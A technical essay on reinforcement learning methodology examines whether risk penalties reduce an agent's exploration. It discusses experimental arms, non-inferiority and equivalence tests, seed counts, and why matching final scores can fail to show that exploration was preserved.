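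The study compared four rewards, each with and without a penalty of 1 for unsafe moves. The simplest gave 100 once the robot had mapped 98% of the area. The second also rewarded every newly seen cell, and the third also subtracted 0.5 for each step that revealed nothing. The fourth added a term that drew the robot towards large unexplored regions nearby. The study tested each of the eight trained policies on 100 random maps.

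The fourth reward with the penalty did better than all the others, including the same reward without the penalty, and mapped 95% of the area in a median of about 605 steps. With the simplest reward, the unpenalised robot had mapped only 6.7% of the area after 1,000 steps. The gap between the penalised robot's upper and lower quartiles was about 70 percentage points, so at least a quarter of its runs had mapped about 70% or more. The penalised policies also generally needed the filter less often.

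For these two rewards, there is no sign that the penalty made the robot map less. But mapping is the robot's task, so these figures measure task performance rather than exploration during training. The filter was on in all eight arms, so unsafe proposals never led to collisions and the penalty discouraged only the proposals. The penalty also replaced the step's reward instead of being subtracted from it, so an overridden move that revealed ten new cells earned −1 instead of 9.

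The design crosses the penalty with several rewards for discovery, which is more than most studies do. It lacks a sweep of λ, a random penalty, a potential-based version of the risk signal, an agent with reduced exploration, an arm without the filter and a data-swap test. Calzolari and colleagues varied the test maps across the 100 simulations but do not report repeated training runs, so chance variation in training could account for some of the differences.

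*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a penalty with a filter. Its main ablation used a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The filter uses a control barrier function, here the distance h to the nearest obstacle or wall, and limits the robot's approach speed to αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away. If the proposed velocity exceeds this limit, the filter makes the smallest correction that meets it. The penalty grows with the size of the violation and with the gap between the proposed and corrected velocities.

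They trained agents with both, either or neither, and tested them in 1,000 random environments. Success meant reaching the goal without a collision.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty and filter | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The risk penalty raised success from 51.4% to 91.9%, so it did not stop this robot from learning. But the task made the robot unlikely to freeze. It earned up to 20 per step for moving towards the goal, which guided it from the start, and lost 10 if it ran out of time, which discouraged waiting.

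With the filter switched off, the agent that had trained with only a filter did worse than the one that had trained with neither. The filter had corrected the agent's dangerous moves during training, so the agent had little incentive to learn to avoid them. An experimenter who includes a filter arm should therefore test it with the filter on and off.

Yang and colleagues credit their method with safer exploration, but they measured success and safety violations, not what the agents explored. Their comparison also has no arm truly without a penalty (λ = 0), because every agent lost 1 point of reward for hitting an obstacle or a wall. It also lacks a sweep of the penalty weight λ, a random penalty, a potential-based version of the penalty, an exploration bonus crossed with the penalty, an agent with reduced exploration, and a data-swap test.

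### Reading the results

In the table, "explores less" means less exploration of acceptable states than the same agent at λ = 0.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Harmful visits do not fall at any λ | The penalty does not work, so the experiment has not tested the claim |
| The agent with deliberately reduced exploration looks like the ordinary one | The measures or the tasks are too insensitive, and equal results under a penalty prove nothing |
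| The penalised agent explores less, but the random-penalty agents do not | The loss comes from where the penalty falls |
| The penalised and random-penalty agents both explore less | Lower, noisier or rescaled rewards may be enough to explain the loss |
| The agent explores less under the potential-based version too | The risk signal disrupts learning even when the best policy stays the same |
| Penalty plus bonus matches bonus alone, but penalty alone falls short of neither | The bonus makes up for the penalty |
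| The agent explores less under the penalty but not under the filter | The negative reward causes the loss, not the lack of access to harmful states |
| The penalised agent scores lower on the task, but fresh learners do equally well with its data | The agent found what it needed, and the changed reward explains its lower score |
| Fresh learners do worse with the penalised agent's data, and its coverage is lower | The agent probably missed something useful |
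| Fresh learners do worse with the penalised agent's data, but its coverage is the same | It may have tried too few actions in each state, or the learners may be struggling with passive data |
| The agent explores less only where waiting is free | The agent is settling for the free option, and a charge for waiting may help |
| The agent explores less even where risk is irrelevant to the goal | The penalty is spreading to harmless states, or the set-up has a fault such as unequal reward scaling |
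| Some range of λ reduces harmful visits in every environment without reducing exploration or the value of the data, and the test does detect deliberately reduced exploration | This is the strongest support for the claim, for that kind of agent and risk signal |

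## When matching final performance shows that exploration was kept

Most studies of risk penalties run only a few of these arms and report little besides scores. Matching final scores show that a penalised agent explored as much as an unpenalised one only if exploring less would have changed its score.

### What counts as a match

Suppose an experimenter trains ten robots without a penalty and ten with one. The unpenalised robots reach the goal in 60% of test episodes on average and the penalised ones in 57%, with a standard deviation between seeds of 10 percentage points in each group. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.5, which means that a gap at least this large would appear in about half of such experiments even if the penalty had no effect. Many papers would report "no significant difference", and many readers would conclude that the penalty did no harm.

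The data do not show that. The standard error of the difference is 0.10 × √(2/10), or 0.045, and the 90% confidence interval for the change is

−0.03 ± 1.73 × 0.045

which runs from about −0.11 to +0.05. The penalty may have done nothing, or it may have cost the robots more than a sixth of their successes.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warned reinforcement learning researchers that a non-significant test only means there is too little evidence of a difference. Small samples can also suggest a difference where none exists. In their opening example, two algorithms that perform equally well differ significantly (p = 0.031) on a simulated running robot when each is run with five seeds.

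A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter first fixes a margin δ, the largest loss that will still count as no meaningful loss. Let d be the mean score with the penalty minus the mean score without it. As *Multiple testing* (2026) sets out for a new treatment and a standard one, the two hypotheses are

H₀: d ≤ −δ  and  H₁: d > −δ

The null hypothesis is that the penalty does unacceptable harm. It is rejected at the 5% level if the lower end of the 90% interval lies above −δ. With δ = 0.05, the ten-seed experiment fails the test because the lower end of its interval is −0.11. With so few seeds and this much spread, the penalised robots would have to score almost 0.03 higher than the others to pass.

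An equivalence test also rules out a large gain, so the whole interval must lie between −δ and +δ. For a risk penalty, non-inferiority is usually the right claim, since it isn't a problem if the penalised robot does better. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) separates the two claims and requires a stricter 95% interval for non-inferiority. When a result supports neither claim, the paper reports that instead of calling it equivalence.

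Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, tested a bonus for acting as the agent had in its best episodes. Across ten paired seeds in the survival game Crafter, the score was 0.097 higher with the bonus than without it, from a baseline of about 4.8, with a 95% interval from −0.129 to +0.325. They call the difference unresolved. If they had set a margin of 0.2 beforehand, the same results would have established that the bonus did no meaningful harm, but not that it had no effect.

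The result therefore depends heavily on the margin, and an experimenter who picks it after seeing the interval can make almost any result pass. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, instead of a round number. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) gives three reasons for its margin. One that suits this problem well is that the margin is about a tenth of the effect being studied. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) examines what an experimenter can still claim with a margin calculated from the data. An experimenter who didn't fix a margin can at least report the interval and let readers judge whether a loss of up to 0.11 matters to them.

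### How many seeds it takes

For equal numbers of seeds in both arms and no true difference, the number needed per arm is roughly

n = 2σ² · (1.645 + 0.842)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate and 0.842 to an 80% chance of passing. With σ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, n is 50. At ten seeds, a penalty that does no harm at all would pass only about 28% of the time.

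| Design | Seeds per arm |
|---|---|
| Non-inferiority, margin 0.05, no true loss | 50 |
| The same with a 95% interval | 63 |
| Equivalence within 0.05 in both directions | 69 |
| Non-inferiority when the true loss is 0.02 | 138 |
| Non-inferiority with a margin of 0.025 | 198 |
| Non-inferiority, margin 0.05, standard deviation 0.35 | 606 |

The last row is plausible when a task depends on finding one hidden route, because runs tend to split into those that find it and those that don't. If half the runs score 0.95 and the other half 0.25, the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.35. So the most informative tasks for studying exploration may also need the most seeds.

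*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) derives the equivalence version of this formula and applies it to a real comparison of two ways to train an image model. The methods differed by less than 0.006 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the model separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01. With two runs per method, the chance of establishing equivalence was about 3%. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

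The figure of 12 depends on a spread estimated from four runs, and its approximate 95% interval is 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest planning with a cautious upper estimate of the spread from a pilot experiment, and never using fewer than five runs.

Testing each trained robot for longer only slightly reduces the number of seeds needed. If the success rates come from 100 test episodes per robot, chance in those episodes contributes 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.0024 to the variance of 0.01. Testing for 1,000 episodes per robot reduces the number of seeds from 50 to 39, but more testing can't reduce it below 38 because the rest of the variance comes from training. Using the same seeds in both arms also helps if paired runs tend to do well or badly together. With a correlation of 0.5, 25 pairs would be enough. But paired runs diverge once the penalty starts to change what the robot does,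 so the correlation may be much lower than that.

An average over a few seeds can also hide large effects in both directions. On ten Atari games, the bonus that Pham and colleagues tested changed the median score by +4.0, −43.2 and +51.1 percentage points on three seeds. The mean change is +4.0, which could be mistaken for matching performance.

### Testing the exploration measures as well

The same tests apply to coverage, entropy and other exploration measures, which measure exploration more directly than a score does. Suppose the unpenalised robots cover 90% of the acceptable cells and the penalised ones 88%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and a margin of 5. With ten seeds per arm, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −5.1 to +1.1 points, so the claim that exploration was kept narrowly fails because the interval extends past the margin. With 20 seeds per arm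 and the same averages and standard deviation, the interval would run from −4.1 to +0.1 and the claim would pass.

The margin for entropy H is easier to interpret as a percentage drop in e^H, the effective number of cells. A designer who will accept a 10% drop in that number should set the margin for H at 0.105, because e^(−0.105) is 0.90.

Each run either finds a good solution or doesn't, so comparing the share of runs that succeed takes many seeds. If 80% of unpenalised runs find the side passage and the margin is ten percentage points, the test needs 198 seeds per arm to have an 80% chance of passing. That is infeasible for a large language model but takes little compute on a small grid. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) ran 2,048 seeds for each setting of their grid experiments.

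To support a complete claim about a penalty, an experimenter must show that visits to harmful states fall, using an ordinary test of a difference, and that coverage of acceptable states and the score are both non-inferior. If all three tests must pass, the experimenter doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because each extra test makes the claim harder to establish. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing and the three are independent, they will all pass only 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 78 seeds per arm for the margin of 0.05 on the score. An experimenter who tries ten penalty weights and reports the one that passes does need a correction.

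### How much a match tells us

Suppose the scores do match. How far this should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a match was if the agent had lost exploration. To keep things simple, assume that the penalty either left exploration alone or cut it by half. Then

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if exploration was kept) / (chance of a match if it was halved)

If matching final performance has a probability of 0.95 when exploration was kept and 0.90 when it was halved, the likelihood ratio is 1.06. Someone who was 50% confident that exploration was kept should now be 51% confident, so they have learned almost nothing from the experiment. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the ratio is 9.5 and their confidence should rise to 90%. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach 70%.

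The table gives these probabilities for the design with 50 seeds per arm and a margin of 0.05, assuming that the penalty affects the score only through exploration.

| Cost of halving exploration, in success rate | Chance of passing if exploration was halved | Confidence that it was kept after a pass, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 44% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 94% |
| 0.10 | Below 0.01% | Above 99.9% |

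In the top row, the experimenter learns nothing about exploration, even though the statistics are correct. More seeds would not help, because they would raise the chance of passing equally whether exploration was kept or reduced.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug trials face the same problem. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes CAP-IT, a trial that compared lower doses and shorter courses of a treatment with higher and longer ones. The trial set a non-inferiority margin of 8 percentage points in the rate at which patients needed treatment again. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. The whole interval was below the margin, so the trial met its standard.

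If nearly all the patients in such a trial would have recovered without any drug, a low dose would match a high dose, and so would a placebo. Trial designers therefore ask for assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. The most direct way to show it is to include a placebo arm and find that the placebo does worse. When withholding treatment would be wrong, they have to rely on earlier trials in which the standard drug beat a placebo under similar conditions.

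The arm with deliberately reduced exploration serves as the placebo, and there is rarely an ethical reason to leave it out. Its results should also help set the margin. If reducing exploration lowers success by 0.20, a penalised agent within a margin of 0.05 keeps at least three quarters of the benefit of the extra exploration. But if the drop is only 0.03, the agent with reduced exploration would itself be within the margin, so passing the test would be very weak evidence that the penalised agent kept exploring.

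Even if the arm with reduced ε does much worse, matching final performance may not show that exploration was kept under the risk penalty. Cutting ε reduces exploration everywhere, whereas a risk penalty reduces it mostly near hazards. If the goal is hard to find but far from any hazard, cutting ε could lower performance severely while the penalty's reduction in exploration doesn't lower it at all. This is another reason to include the environment whose best solution lies beyond a risky stretch.

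### Matches that say nothing about exploration

Some tasks, like the easy version of catching a ball in a cup, need so little exploration that losing some would not noticeably affect final performance. Zhou and colleagues studied resetting, which returns an agent to its starting point at intervals during training. One of their tasks was MountainCar, in which a car must get out of a valley. In a version with a deeper valley and a reward only at the goal, moderate resetting helped the car find the goal more often and learn sooner. In the standard valley, the car found the goal reliably without resetting, and resetting brought no benefit. A penalty that reduced exploration by a similar amount might not noticeably change final performance there either.

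*Curious Explorer* (2021) reports both this problem and its opposite. It gave learning algorithms extra exploration on two families of tasks in which the reward gets harder to find as the depth increases. At depth 5, the extra exploration made no visible difference. At depth 20, it greatly helped an algorithm called TRPO, but a simpler one, REINFORCE, earned no reward with or without it. Testing only REINFORCE at depth 20 would therefore have shown matching final performance despite the difference in exploration.

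Final scores can also match because both robots have reached the maximum score. When the robot at the crossing acts at random one time in ten, it makes its 200 practice attempts within about 400 episodes without a penalty, but takes about 4,000 episodes with λ = 1. After 10,000 episodes, both robots are skilled and succeed every time, so their final scores are identical, even though the penalised robot made roughly a tenth as many attempts during the first 400 episodes. An experimenter could see the difference by testing both robots at intervals instead of only at the end.

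Final performance has to be measured on the task reward. Suppose the unpenalised warehouse robot takes the staircase, while the penalised one has never found the side passage and takes the long aisle. On the penalised reward with λ = 5, the staircase is worth 2.79 and the aisle 3.87, so the robot that explored badly appears to be ahead. On the task reward, the staircase is worth 7.29 and the aisle 3.87.

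Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found a similar distortion in practice. They trained a language model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool, and compared three rewards. With one seed, the reward that gave some credit for well-formed wrong answers reached the highest peak, 0.358, but the model trained with it had the lowest best rate of exactly correct answers, 20.5%. At the first measurement, the three versions had nearly the same rate of correct answers, but their average rewards differed by a factor of 2.5.

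Something other than exploration may also give an agent the information it needs. If both warehouse robots start with a recording of the side passage, both can learn to use it without having to find it. Frequent feedback has much the same effect. When Zhou and colleagues gave the car in the deeper valley a reward of −1 on every step, it received useful information whether or not it reached the goal. Finding the goal was no longer the main difficulty, and the learning curves with and without resetting largely overlapped.

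In language models, pretraining can substitute for exploration. According to Jayadas and colleagues, earlier researchers could not reliably teach models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters to search by reinforcement learning alone, and succeeded only by also training them to imitate a larger model. If a penalised model and an unpenalised one both imitate the same teacher, they may score alike even if neither explores much. The prompt also affects the score. Before any training, a shorter prompt raised the 0.8-billion-parameter model's score 6.6-fold, and choosing the best of 12 variants raised it roughly another 1.7-fold. It is therefore important to report the model's score before training, since only the improvement on that score can reflect what the model found in training.

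Unequal training budgets can create a match or hide one. With one of Jayadas and colleagues' seeds, the model rewarded only for exact answers reached a test score of 0.249 within 180 training steps, while the model also given credit for format reached 0.308. By step 310, the exact-answer model had reached 0.318. Comparing its 310-step run with the other model's 180-step run would have shown a match.

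The unit used to measure training length also matters. Pham and colleagues compared their Atari agents, which made 10 million decisions, with published agents that made 50 million. But each of their agents' decisions lasted four times as many frames, so the totals were 160 million and 200 million frames. Their agents also used a different neural network. Without any bonus, switching to that network raised the median score from 56% to 153% of human level, a gain that could easily outweigh any loss from reduced exploration.

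The comparison also depends on which checkpoint counts as final. Jayadas and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint out of roughly 18 to 31. If an experimenter did the same with a penalised agent that learned well at first and then froze, the reported score would come from before the freeze.

Finally, a penalty might reduce exploration while helping the agent learn from what it finds, for instance by giving it feedback on steps that would otherwise earn no reward. Suppose unpenalised robots find the side passage in 80% of runs and learn to use it in three quarters of those, while penalised robots find it in 60% of runs and always learn to use it. Both groups use the passage in 60% of runs, even though the penalised robots find it a quarter less often.

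The grid experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that learning speed can change even when an agent's way of exploring does not. Their agent moved completely at random throughout training, so its way of exploring could not improve. Resetting still sped up its learning, by more than it sped up the search for the goal, because information about the reward spread back to the start in fewer episodes. A data-swap test can help separate the effects of exploration and learning speed.

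### Inferring exploration from reward and few failures

Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) rely on this kind of inference in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*. Their agent, EVAC, is designed for rare dangers. It maximises CVaR, but an agent that has seen few disasters cannot estimate its worst returns well. EVAC therefore fits a standard statistical curve for extreme values to the tail of the returns and uses it to make up for the missing data.

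In one task, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah has a 5% chance of losing 50 points of reward on each step where it exceeds a speed limit. In two others, Hopper and Walker2d, the robot risks a penalty when it leans too far. Every step over the limit counts as a failure, even if it brings no penalty. The table compares EVAC with D-SAC, a risk-averse method that also rewards randomness, using averages over five trained agents.

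| Task | Failures, D-SAC | Failures, EVAC | Reward, D-SAC | Reward, EVAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 27.4% | 2.9% | 1,522 | 1,502 |
| Hopper | 50.5% | 3.7% | 374 | 257 |
| Walker2d | 20.2% | 3.0% | 588 | 173 |

Somavaji NS and colleagues conclude from these results that EVAC agents still explore systematically within the safe regions. In an appendix, they varied how often the HalfCheetah penalty occurs and again took high reward with few failures as evidence that the agent "still explores reasonably while being risk averse".

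The HalfCheetah result rules out the worst case, in which the robot avoids failures by not moving, because such a robot could not have earned a reward of about 1,500. The methods also trained for the same number of steps and used networks of the same design to estimate returns, so the budgets look fair.

But it is much weaker evidence of how widely the agents explored. HalfCheetah normally rewards forward speed on every step, so a robot can gradually improve its first clumsy gait and then stay below the limit. The study has no arm with less exploration, so it doesn't show that such an agent would have scored lower. It also has no arm without a penalty and no measure of exploration. EVAC could match D-SAC even if the penalty had reduced exploration in both.

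The reported results also do not establish that the scores match. The 90% interval for the difference on HalfCheetah, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about −280 to +240, so the data do not exclude a loss of 18%. It is unclear whether the reported reward includes the penalties. If it does, failures lowered D-SAC's reward by about 690 per 1,000-step episode and EVAC's by about 70. On the task reward alone, D-SAC would score about 2,210 and EVAC about 1,570.

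The argument depends on a high reward, and EVAC did not earn one on the other two robots. On Walker2d it earned less than a third of what D-SAC did, although Somavaji NS and colleagues describe the rewards as roughly comparable. A robot that barely moves would also seldom lean too far, so we can't tell from the few failures whether EVAC explored carefully or explored very little.

In another test, a robot has to reach a goal by going round one large hazard. Every EVAC agent avoided the hazard and scored 5.71, which is probably the highest possible score. An agent that had found only one way round would have scored the same as an agent that had explored the whole floor.

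### Why a lower score does not prove a loss

As the data-swap example showed, a penalised warehouse robot that has tried every route still scores below an unpenalised one, because it correctly prefers the side passage to the stairs. A lower score was almost certain here whether or not the penalty reduced exploration, so it is very weak evidence that it did.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of this with the discount γ instead of a penalty. They calculated the best routes through a grid with a cliff and an occasional gust of wind directly from the map. With a low γ, the best route was long and kept well away from the cliff, and with γ = 0.99 it was shorter and riskier. These calculations involve no exploration, so lost exploration cannot explain the longer routes.

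When Somavaji NS and colleagues trained the EVAC agent to optimize for the worst 1% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%, its reward on HalfCheetah fell from 1,502 to 873 and its failure rate fell from 2.9% to 1.0%. Running more slowly may be the correct behavior for a more cautious robot, but the agent may also have tried fewer gaits during training, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

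On a small map, an experimenter can calculate the best return that a safe policy could achieve and compare the penalised robot's return with it. In the warehouse, the best safe policy takes the side passage, so a penalised robot that does the same has lost no return that a safe policy could achieve. In larger environments nobody knows the best safe return, so the data-swap test is the better guide.

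### What a valid match leaves open

Even on a suitable task with enough seeds, matching final performance shows only that the agent kept the exploration that the task rewards. For example, the warehouse robot that neglected 29% of the acceptable cells but found the side passage would still get the best safe return. Similarly, two language models can have the same pass@1 but different pass@k.

Those neglected states may matter later. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents on a grid of 25 cells. The agents always started in the same corner, and the goal was at the other end of the same edge. Some agents used ε-greedy exploration, and others used a bonus for actions they had rarely tried. Both kinds soon achieved the best possible return from that corner.

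Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu then started the trained agents from a different corner, where the best route to the same goal is twice as long. The agents with the bonus reliably took the best route. The ε-greedy agents did worse and varied much more over 100 runs, even with the value of ε that gave the best results in this test. The training scores had shown no sign of this difference.

That training task was easy, and both methods performed as well as it allowed, so their matching performance would not have met the conditions above. A harder task would narrow the gap only if its good solutions happened to pass through the states that the new start requires. If a designer expects the robot's starting point or goal to change, it is therefore worth testing the trained robots from cells where they never started in training, which requires only more test episodes.
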